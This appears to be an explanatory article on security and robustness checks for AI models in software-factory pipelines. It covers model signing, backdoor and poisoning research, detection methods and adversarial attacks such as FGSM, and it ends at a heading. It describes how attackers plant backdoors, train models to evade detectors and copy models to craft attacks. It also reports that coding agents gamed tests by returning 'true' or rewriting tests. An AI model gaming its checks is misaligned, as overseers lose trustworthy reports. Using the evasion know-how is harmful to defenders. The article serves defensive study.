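# Model robustness checks in secure AI software factories

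## Software factories, AI models and the meaning of robustness

A software factory is an automated pipeline, with fixed stages, tools and rules, that turns source material into released software. A secure AI software factory is one whose products include AI models and whose security controls cover both the models and the code around them. Its robustness checks test whether a model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change, either by chance (fog in front of a camera, typing errors in a message) or because an attacker changed them. Some checks also look for tampering with the training data or the model file.

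Many of the tools in a secure AI software factory are older than the models that now pass through it. Engineers built them to establish where software came from and whether it has known flaws. This information is useful for models too, but it doesn't show how a model will behave.

### From programming halls to automated pipelines

The term "software factory" dates from the late 1960s. *The Software Factory* (Cusumano, 1992) describes a 1968 proposal by R.W. Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, for programmers to work inside a single computer-controlled environment with standard tools and records of past cost and productivity. Hitachi opened the first facility to carry the name in 1969. The first in the United States belonged to System Development Corporation, a Department of Defense (DoD) contractor that put about 200 programmers into a factory in Santa Monica in 1975 and 1976. Roughly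 ten projects went through it, and managers said that all but one came in on time and within budget. The factory still fell into disuse because the tools were hard to transfer between projects and program managers preferred to build their own software. Some of its methods spread to other firms after DoD hired System Development Corporation to write guidelines for buying military software.

Those factories were ways of organising people, but the modern military version needs far fewer people. *Enterprise DevSecOps Reference Design* (DoD, 2019) defines a software factory as a "software assembly plant" that contains several pipelines and produces deployable software with minimal human intervention. (DevSecOps means running development, security and operations as one process.) The design divides the life of software into nine phases, and the factory automates five of them (develop, build, test,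 release and deliver). The later phases of deployment, operation and monitoring lie outside the factory. The design explicitly covers AI software. The US Air Force had already set up its first factory, Kessel Run, in 2017, and *Newest Air Force Software Factory Aims to Help AFRL, Attritable Aircraft Programs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counted 17 in 2022.

The DoD design also includes control gates, which are points in the pipeline where a product, such as a model, must meet a stated condition before it can move on. Either software or a person can check the condition. DoD advises teams to start with more human intervention and reduce it as they come to trust the automation.

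### One build, from source to signed release

In 2022, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source cloud software, followed with a civilian reference architecture for software factories. An earlier CNCF guide had listed more than 50 ways to secure a software supply chain and mentioned a "secure software factory" without explaining how to build one. Alexander Floyd Marshall, who announced the architecture for CNCF's security group, presented it as filling that gap.

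The architecture separates two kinds of assurance, provenance and trustworthiness. Provenance is a verifiable record of what a product was built from, who built it and how. Trustworthiness, in CNCF's sense, is assurance that the product does what its supplier claims and is safe to run. CNCF deals almost entirely with provenance and refers readers to other sources for trustworthiness.

Suppose a developer changes a payment service and wants to release the new version. In CNCF's design the build runs roughly as follows.

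1. **Trigger.** The approved change starts the pipeline. A component called an admission controller checks the planned steps against the organisation's policies. Other components confirm the identity of the machine and of the process running on it, and a "pipeline observer" records inputs, outputs and times, then signs the record.
2. **Source.** The pipeline fetches one specific version of the code.
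3. **Dependencies.** It then downloads the outside software that the service needs. CNCF keeps this step apart from the previous one because some package managers can run arbitrary commands during installation. With a signed record of the source already in hand, the pipeline can check afterwards that no installation altered it.
4. **Build.** The pipeline turns the code into a runnable product, called an artefact, with no network access. The build task can read only the source and dependencies collected earlier, and it writes its result to fresh storage. Engineers call such a build hermetic.
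5. **Publication.** The pipeline computes a hash of the artefact (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), signs it and stores it with its records. Whoever deploys the service can verify the signatures before running it.

The records from these steps are attestations, which are signed statements about an artefact. Test reports can also be issued as attestations, and CNCF recommends linking each report to the exact artefact it describes. Marshall argues that nobody should trust a claim about a product's security without trusting the origin of the evidence for it, and gives this as perhaps the most important reason for starting with provenance. The same applies to models, because a good robustness score means little if someone could have replaced the model file after the test. However, a signature protects the report without improving the test behind it. Reports can also become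 outdated. CNCF notes, for example, that a vulnerability report lists only the flaws known at the time of the build.

### Two uses of "AI software factory"

One use of the phrase extends this idea to a pipeline that produces AI models. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, describes an assembly line for organisations that run thousands of models. New data triggers retraining, and a configuration file determines what to train. The line scans and signs each model and records the data, code and pipeline run that produced it. If a newly trained model performs worse, the evaluation step can stop it from reaching users.

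The other use is a pipeline in which AI agents write the software, though the product itself may contain no model. The clearest case is StrongDM, a maker of access-management software. In February 2026 its chief technology officer described the approach in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). The team, founded in July 2025, does not allow humans to write or review the code. People supply specifications and test scenarios, and agents write and revise code until the results are good enough.

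This went wrong early on in an instructive way. Agents found that a program which simply returns "true" will pass a narrowly written test. An agent with access to the tests could also rewrite them to suit its code. The team therefore moved to scenarios, descriptions of a user's whole task, and often stored them outside the codebase. It also replaced the usual pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction:

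satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs through all scenarios

The judge is often a language model. The team built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits or risking damage to real systems.

The programmer Simon Willison saw working demonstrations of the system during a visit in October 2025, which gives some outside confirmation that it exists and runs. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an external quality team. It is harder to judge how well the factory works, because McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores or defect counts. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* notes that no industry standard defines a sufficient score. It also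 points out that the same class of technology writes and judges the code, so the writer and judge may miss the same error. This seems a serious problem. Hiding the scenarios makes it harder for an agent to game a test, but does not help catch a mistake that the writer and judge share.

By the autumn of 2026 this second use was common. Fathima's *How to Build an AI Software Factory* uses the phrase for fleets of agents that open, review and merge code changes, with a gate at each of five stages. *How we built a software factory that builds itself* (Webster, 2026), from the build-automation company CircleCI, describes a factory that turns a request into a change that is ready to merge. *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (Osmani, 2026) is a guide to building a factory "that still has an owner".

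"Secure AI software factory" has no standard definition, and similar names can refer to different things. Trend Micro's *Secure AI Factory*, for example, is a platform of hardware, Nvidia software and security tools for companies that want to run AI. Here the term means a pipeline that produces AI models under security controls. Factories that use coding agents are also relevant when the agent's own model needs testing. These agents read code, documentation and requests that outsiders may have written, and their mistakes can end up in the product.

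### How a model enters the pipeline, and what the usual gates check

A model is mostly a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. In a guide to attacks on models, Red Hat treats datasets as build inputs and weights as build outputs. Training takes the place of compiling in ordinary software. Many teams start from a base model that someone else trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. The downloaded model is then also an input, and Red Hat recommends handling it like any outside code by verifying its origin, locking it to an exact version and scanning it for anomalies.

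The analogy between software and models is useful, but reviewers cannot check a model's behaviour by reading it as they would code. If a payment service must reject a certain transaction, a programmer writes a rule that a reviewer can read. To get a model to reject the same transaction, a team collects examples and trains the model on them, and no line in the resulting file corresponds to that behaviour.

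The gates in a typical factory reflect its origins in ordinary software. Red Hat's *Trusted software factory* (May 2026) describes a commercial product based on CNCF practices and intended for both applications and AI agents. It lists these checks:

| Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Provenance in the SLSA format, a common framework for supply-chain security | How the factory built the artefact |
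| Signatures at build and at release | The artefact has not changed since signing |
| Software bill of materials, or SBOM | Which components the build contains |
| Static code analysis | The scanner found none of the coding flaws it looks for |
| Malware and vulnerability scans | No component matches a known threat or a publicly listed flaw |
| Hermetic build | Nothing entered the build except its declared inputs |
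| Integration tests | The parts work together in the cases the team wrote |

A policy engine then reads the results and allows or blocks the release.

A model could pass every one of these checks and still fail badly in use. For example, a bank might use a classifier to label card payments as legitimate or fraudulent. The provenance record can show exactly which dataset went into it, the signatures can be valid and the code around it can be free of known flaws, but the bank still won't know how the classifier handles a theft spread over several small purchases. And if someone slipped false examples into the dataset before the factory received it, the factory will accurately record and sign the poisoned version.

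Integration testing is the natural place on Red Hat's list for a test of model behaviour, since it can already block a release, but the list does not mention a robustness test there. In its guide to attacks, Red Hat says that model evaluation must go beyond accuracy, and it recommends stress tests, edge cases, data unlike the training data and searches for hidden triggers. An organisation that buys or builds a standard factory will probably have to add such tests itself.

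### What robustness means

Robustness is a model's ability to keep its performance when inputs or conditions change. To test it, a tester first measures ordinary accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly, then changes the inputs and measures accuracy again. The meaning of the second measurement depends on how the tester chooses the changes.

Natural robustness is robustness to changes that are not intended to cause failure, such as fog, noise or typing errors. The tester applies these changes to every input and averages the results. If a model reads 950 of 1,000 road signs correctly in clear weather and 880 of the same signs in simulated fog, its accuracy falls from 95% to 88%.

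Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that an attacker has chosen to make the model fail. The attacker needs only one change that works, so average performance over typical changes does not measure this kind of robustness. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x* and *y* is the right answer, the model is robust on *x* when *f*(*x′*) = *y* for every altered version *x′* that the attacker is allowed to make. Testers can rarely try every version, so they run an attack that searches for a failure and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Robust accuracy can overstate the model's robustness, since a better attack might have found failures that this one missed.

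A model can be robust to fog or noise and still be easy to attack. Suppose that one in every 100,000 permitted changes to an image makes a model misread it. A tester who tries 1,000 random changes has only about a 1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who can use the model's weights to work out which changes push it towards the wrong answer may need only a few attempts. Good results in fog or noise are therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks.

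The words "allowed to make" matter in that definition because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, and the model would be right to read it as a speed limit sign. Every adversarial test therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It also needs an attack budget, which is the limit on the attacker, such as the size of an input change or the number of attempts.

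For the payment classifier, a threat model might describe a thief who wants to keep using one stolen card. The thief learns only whether each payment goes through, and can vary the amount, time and shop but not the cardholder's past spending. The budget might be 20 attempts, because the bank would block the card after that. A gate could then require that the attack succeed against no more than a stated share of the test cards.

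The result holds only under these assumptions. Red Hat's guide describes how an attacker can send a deployed model many queries, train a copy on the answers, and then test adversarial inputs on the copy without limits or monitoring. This attacker could then use the 20 live attempts on payments that have already fooled the copy. Passing at 20 attempts would be little evidence of robustness against such an attack, and a fair test would need a different threat model.

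### Attacks during training and attacks in use

In an attack at use, the thief leaves the model unchanged and looks for an input that it gets wrong. The weights are still the ones the factory signed, so every provenance check would pass.

Data poisoning is an attack at training time in which someone plants or alters training data to change what a model learns. In an example from Red Hat, a company trains a classifier on community-contributed data. An attacker submits many valid-looking records so that the model learns to treat one type of fraud as normal. Overall accuracy stays acceptable, so a test that reports only the average will not reveal the damage.

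A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. The attacker must plant it during training and set it off in use. In Red Hat's example, a support chatbot fine-tuned by an outside vendor behaves normally until a customer's message contains a rare phrase, then gives a harmful instruction or leaks internal details. Ordinary test sets almost never contain the phrase, so they rarely reveal the backdoor.

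Any poisoning of a model's training data happens before the model reaches the release gate, so its effects are already in the weights, where a test has a chance of finding them. Attacks on the deployed model come later, so the factory has to simulate them, and the results are only as good as the assumptions about what an attacker will know and try.

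## Checks for tampering, poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Suppose a bank wants a language model to draft replies to customers. Its factory downloads a base model from a model hub, a site where developers publish models, and buys a dataset of support conversations for fine-tuning. An attacker may have altered the model's files, hidden malicious code in them, or planted a backdoor during training. The dataset may contain poisoned records. The factory can check for all of these at intake, but it can detect altered files far more reliably than backdoors.

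### Signing the model files

A signature lets the bank confirm that it has the same files the publisher released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it covers everything in a model with one signature. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, recommends the format and sets out the procedure:

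1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens, the pieces of words that the model reads).
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. The bank's pipeline checks that the signer is someone the bank trusts, then checks the signature.
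5. The pipeline hashes the files on its own disk and compares each result with the manifest. If any of them differ, verification fails.

CoSAI recommends verifying right after the download and again just before the pipeline loads the model, since someone could change the files in between.

Traditional signing depends on a private key, and anyone who steals the key can sign malicious files. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through a service such as GitHub or Google and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that identity. Google, which helped to launch OpenSSF's signing software, recommends Sigstore as the default, partly because it records signatures in a log that anyone can audit. NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format.

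A signature helps only if someone checks it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that automates the check on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The tool verifies the model before the main application starts and blocks the application if verification fails. The early version described in the post checks only applications with a particular label, so if an engineer forgets to add the label, the application starts without the check.

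Even with perfect enforcement, a valid signature shows only who signed the files and that they have not changed since. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so it suggests signing at both points. It also says that signing does not guarantee robustness.

As with the poisoned payment data described earlier, an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and the bank's pipeline will accept the signature because it is valid. An attacker can also publish a backdoored model with a matching checksum. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the checksum is not evidence that the model behaves well.

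### Scanning model files for code

Some model files can run code. Pickle, a Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install other software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that loading such a model can run the attacker's code, so the scan has to happen before loading.

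A scanner reads the file without executing it and reports any code that matches known malware or calls functions that a model should not need. It can miss malicious code that does neither. Refusing formats that can carry code is safer, and CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example. The safetensors format, a common alternative, stores the weights as plain numbers.

None of this helps against a backdoor in the weights, because there is no malicious code to find.

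### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models and their training datasets grow. Earlier research usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, including repeat runs and different dataset sizes. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

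Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, or the unpredictability of text, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

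For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so spot checks are unlikely to find them. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the training set would contain 260 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The fine-tuning results are closer to the bank's situation. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. A rule such as "accept up to 0.1% suspect data" would therefore offer little protection.

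However, the figure of 250 comes from a very simple backdoor. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure. A more complicated behaviour, such as misusing a tool in one situation, might take more examples. The team did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows. In a smaller experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

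### Testing the data and the training run

Access controls and encryption do little to stop poisoned records that arrive through an approved supplier. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), an Atlantic Council brief, identifies data poisoning and neural backdoors as two risks that existing security practice does not adequately cover. The table lists the main checks designed for these risks.

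| Check | Inputs | Output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training data, often with a model trained on it | Suspect records | Poisoned records look different from clean ones |
| Anomaly checks during training | Copies of the model saved during training, and trusted data | An alert about unusual changes | Training began clean, and poisoning changes the weights in an unusual way |
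| Retraining without suspect data | The suspect records and the full training procedure | A second model for comparison | The suspect set holds nearly all the poison, and the test inputs reveal its effect |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model files, and for some methods the behaviour of concern | A ranked list of possible triggers | The model leaks its trigger, or a search can reach it |
| Inspection of internal activations | The weights, and prompts chosen by the tester | A score for each prompt | The backdoor produces a distinctive internal pattern |
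| Comparison with a clean model | The suspect model and a trusted version | The words or behaviours that changed most | The trusted version is clean, and the backdoor shows in whatever the method compares |

One way to filter data is to run every record through a model trained on that data and group the records by their activations, the values that the model computes internally. A small group that is clearly separate from the rest is worth inspecting. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that such methods need the poisoned training set itself. The bank can therefore filter the support conversations it bought, but it can't filter the base model's training data unless the publisher releases it.

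Attackers can also offset filtering by planting more poisoned documents than they need. A filter that removes 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker plants 2,500, the same filter leaves 250.

Searching the training data for the trigger phrase may also fail. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen* to test detection methods. They trained some on prompts containing phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then set off the backdoor with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data.

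Checks during training look for changes in the model instead. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a method called POTS, which periodically fine-tunes saved copies of the model on clean data and looks for unusual drift in the weights. POTS misses poison present from the start, which it treats as normal, and backdoors added after the initial training. It also requires access to the training run, so the bank could use it for its own fine-tuning but not for the downloaded model.

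If the bank suspects one supplier, it can retrain without that supplier's records and compare the two models. This is affordable for fine-tuning, but rarely for a large base model. The two models may give nearly identical answers until someone uses the trigger, so it is hard to choose what to compare. In ToxScreen, the average score of backdoored models on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10% for some backdoors. A shift like that is a reason to investigate, but ordinary fine-tuning can also move a benchmark score.

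### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors in open-weight language models without needing a clean model or any knowledge of the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) based it on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that keep recurring in the output, breaks them into candidate triggers and puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts. Each candidate receives a score, averaged over several prompts, with a weight on each part:

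score = attention from the prompt to the candidate + randomness of the output + likelihood of the model's usual answer

A candidate with a low score may be a backdoor trigger. Attention measures how much one part of the text influences the model's processing of another, and a backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and moves it away from the usual answer. The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

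In the researchers' tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and five of six that wrote insecure code when given their trigger. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

This uncertainty matters at a gate because backdoored models are probably rare. If one in 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor and a scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every backdoored model it scanned. Engineers may start to ignore the alarms unless they can confirm them quickly. Microsoft's method has an advantage here because it produces a candidate trigger that an engineer can try.

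The main weakness of Microsoft's scanner is that it relies on the model having memorised fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test did not run the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps would have almost no leaked text to analyse.

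Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct search for a defender who knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean model for comparison. They added the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each candidate produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. A real defender's pool might not contain the trigger, and is unlikely to if the trigger is a long phrase. Three methods that used gradients (calculations of how small input changes affect the output) to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one.

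The search also found many working strings that nobody had planted. These were jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to do what it was trained to refuse. In one model built to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. A gate might reasonably reject that model anyway, but for being easy to manipulate rather than for having a proven backdoor.

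Some methods work without access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether repeatedly feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts would lead it to produce its own backdoor trigger. The best result was 10 activations in 142 rounds, on a Qwen-3 model, while clean models produced two false activations in 1,185 rounds. These rates are per round, so they can't be compared with Microsoft's per-model rates, but they suggest that a tester would need many rounds.

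### Inspecting activations

A backdoor trigger can produce a detectable pattern in a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features only indicated that the trigger was present and did not control the response, so removing them would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

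The researchers already knew the triggers, but a factory does not have them when it takes in a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that activate the backdoor. Other detectors learn from general examples of good and bad behaviour, but building them still requires some idea of what the backdoor does. Activation checks are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use, when an attacker eventually has to supply the trigger, than for approving it beforehand.

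### Comparing the model with a clean version

When a vendor fine-tunes a public base model, the bank can compare the result with the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested three methods, which compare the models' weights, their activations on ordinary text and their probabilities for the next word. Each method turns the differences into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

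Researchers planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and varied the training to create 12 test settings. The best method, which compares weights, placed a word related to the backdoor among the first ten words on its list in 11 of the 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an engineer would have to recognise it, so this result measures how useful the list is and is not a detection rate.

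An attacker can also train the model to evade the comparison. When the researchers penalised the model for behaving differently from the original on prompts without the trigger, the methods based on activations and word probabilities mostly failed. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoor from the weight comparison. No method withstood both attacks, so it makes sense to run more than one.

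Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also compares weights, but looks for the trigger and never runs the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token. These raw scores are not much use alone, since two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank tokens in a similar order (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares the suspect with several clean fine-tunes of the same base:

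standard score = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of the clean scores

The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens for a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. One version of the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after a correction for differences in the overall size of the weight changes. The models were small, however, and an attacker who trained the model to keep the detector's score low defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

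This whole approach may work less well on large models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. In a passage that Khilar quotes, it concludes that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Comparison also leaves the bank's downloaded base model unchecked. A backdoor that was already in the base will be in both models, so comparing them will show little or no difference. The bank would need to compare the base with a trusted earlier version, which may not exist.

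Tanveer's scanner can work without a reference model. In a test on 22 model files, it labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored". It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean files, "suspicious". A gate that blocked only files labelled "backdoored" would have missed one backdoored file and raised no false alarms. Blocking both labels would have rejected every file. Tanveer used these files while developing the scanner, so results on new files could be worse.

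No detector is guaranteed to find every backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Khilar notes that these proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the training data, and cites an argument that defenders can, in principle, always recover backdoors planted that way.

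### A proposed government trial

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed that the government test how well AI companies can prevent and find backdoors. It wants a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, with a director chosen by the secretaries of commerce and defense. Red teams, which play the attacker, would look for ways to plant a backdoor during data collection and later training at leading AI companies. Blue teams would assess existing defences and identify what is missing. The pilot is modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a government exercise that exposed weaknesses in military networks and civilian infrastructure. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multi-year programme costing billions of dollars.

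IFP says that there are "no known strategies for detecting, preventing, or mitigating" backdoors of this kind, and that researchers disagree about which approach is most likely to work. It considers TrojAI the right kind of programme, but too small and too distant from the companies that build the most advanced models. Microsoft's scanner finds many simple backdoors in models of moderate size, so the claim that there are no known strategies is now too strong. The claim is still fair for complex triggers and for attackers who know how the detector works.

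The proposal would also address a weakness in most of the 2026 results, where the researchers who tested the detectors also planted nearly all of the backdoors. A separate red team could choose triggers the defenders had not anticipated. It could also work on the largest commercial models, whereas the biggest model in these tests had 70 billion parameters.

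## Tests with degraded and adversarial inputs

A model with intact files and clean training data can still misclassify a road sign in fog, or one that someone has altered to cause an error. Tests for these failures are most advanced for models that classify images or detect objects in them, but the methods also apply to radar and other sensor data.

### Accuracy as conditions get worse

A corruption test applies one kind of damage at a time to a labelled test set and increases the severity in steps. Noise, blur, fog, low light and heavy compression are typical choices. At each step the tester records

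accuracy at severity *s* = images classified correctly at severity *s* ÷ all test images

and compares it with clean accuracy, the result on the undamaged images. Object detectors need a different score, one that also counts whether the model put each object in the right place. If the damage shifts or stretches the image, the tester has to move the correct answers to match. US defence pipelines can use a toolkit called NRTK to generate such changes automatically.

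The results form a curve, and two models with the same average can have very different curves. In this invented example, both models average 84% over the five levels of fog.

| Fog severity | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Model B | 95% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 90% | 49% |

Model B is better at every level of fog except the thickest, where it misreads about half the signs. A factory might accept it for a vehicle that stops in thick fog but not for one that has to keep driving. A gate that checked only the average would not distinguish the two models.

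*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports classifiers' accuracy on corrupted versions of common image benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 94.78% on clean images to 73.46% on corrupted ones, while the best model's falls from 96.56% to 92.78%. ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, is harder. An ordinary model drops from 76.72% to 39.48%, and the best from 81.38% to 67.55%.

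These figures average results over many kinds of damage, so they can hide a weakness to one kind. In a test with the thickest fog, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 74.4%. Three models trained to resist attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, even though such training helps on average across all the corruptions. A factory that builds road-sign readers would therefore want a separate limit for fog.

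### Why simulated damage may not match the field

A severity level is a software setting and does not correspond to a measured visibility, so a team has to photograph real scenes to learn which level resembles the fog its cameras will operate in. The filters are also crude. A simple fog filter treats near and far objects alike, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. In 2022 Croce and colleagues added a newer set of ImageNet corruptions, partly because it takes the geometry of the scene into account and partly because existing models might have become too well adapted to the older set.

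Other field conditions may not be in the simulator. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, gives the examples of dirt building up on a sensor, landscapes slowly changing in satellite images, and sensor software updates that can alter the data enough to matter. A model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate when it freezes. Models also cannot reliably recognise that an input is unlike their training data, so they may give no warning.

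Corruption tests usually apply one change at a time, but a real camera may face rain, poor light and a dirty lens at once. The most direct way to check the simulation is to compare its drop in accuracy with the drop on a small set of labelled images from the field. If the real drop is much larger, the simulation is too mild and the gate's threshold is a poor guide to accuracy in the field.

### The attacker's maximisation problem

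In an adversarial test, the tester searches for the most damaging change within a limit. Let *x* be the input, *y* the right answer and *f* the model. The loss *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) is a number that grows as the model's answer to the altered input *x′* gets worse. The attacker tries to solve

maximise *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε

where *d* measures the size of the change and ε is the attack budget. Most image tests use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can move every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The other common choice, the ℓ2 distance, is the straight-line length of the whole change, so a large change in one place uses up budget for the rest.

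*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that finding the worst-case input exactly is usually infeasible, so attacks only approximate it.

A small linear classifier is an exception. Suppose it has two inputs and weights (2, −1), and answers "stop sign" when its score is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the score is

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4

The attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.15. The first weight is positive, so lowering the first coordinate lowers the score. The second weight is negative, so the attacker raises the second coordinate. The altered input is (0.15, 0.35), with a score of

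2 × 0.15 − 1 × 0.35 = −0.05

The score has fallen by 0.15 × (2 + 1) = 0.45, and the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign". In general, the lowest score the attacker can reach is the original score minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here the attacker can flip the decision with any budget above 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.133, so the classifier is provably robust on this input at a budget of 0.13 but not at 0.15.

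Random noise would rarely reveal this. If a tester picked changes uniformly from those the 0.15 budget allows, only one in 144 would flip the decision.

### FGSM, the one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this reasoning into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each input value:

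*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

The sign is +1 where raising a value increases the loss and −1 where lowering it does. In the linear example the signs are (−1, +1), which gives the same altered input as before. FGSM is exact for two-class linear classifiers like this one. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

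The effect grows with the number of inputs, because many tiny changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. In a linear classifier with an average weight size of 0.01, changing each value by 8/255 can move the score by almost 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's behaviour is more non-linear in the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) than in a random direction. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. FGSM still fools many networks, but because it takes a single straight step, it can easily miss a failure that lies along a curved path.

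### PGD, the repeated-step attack

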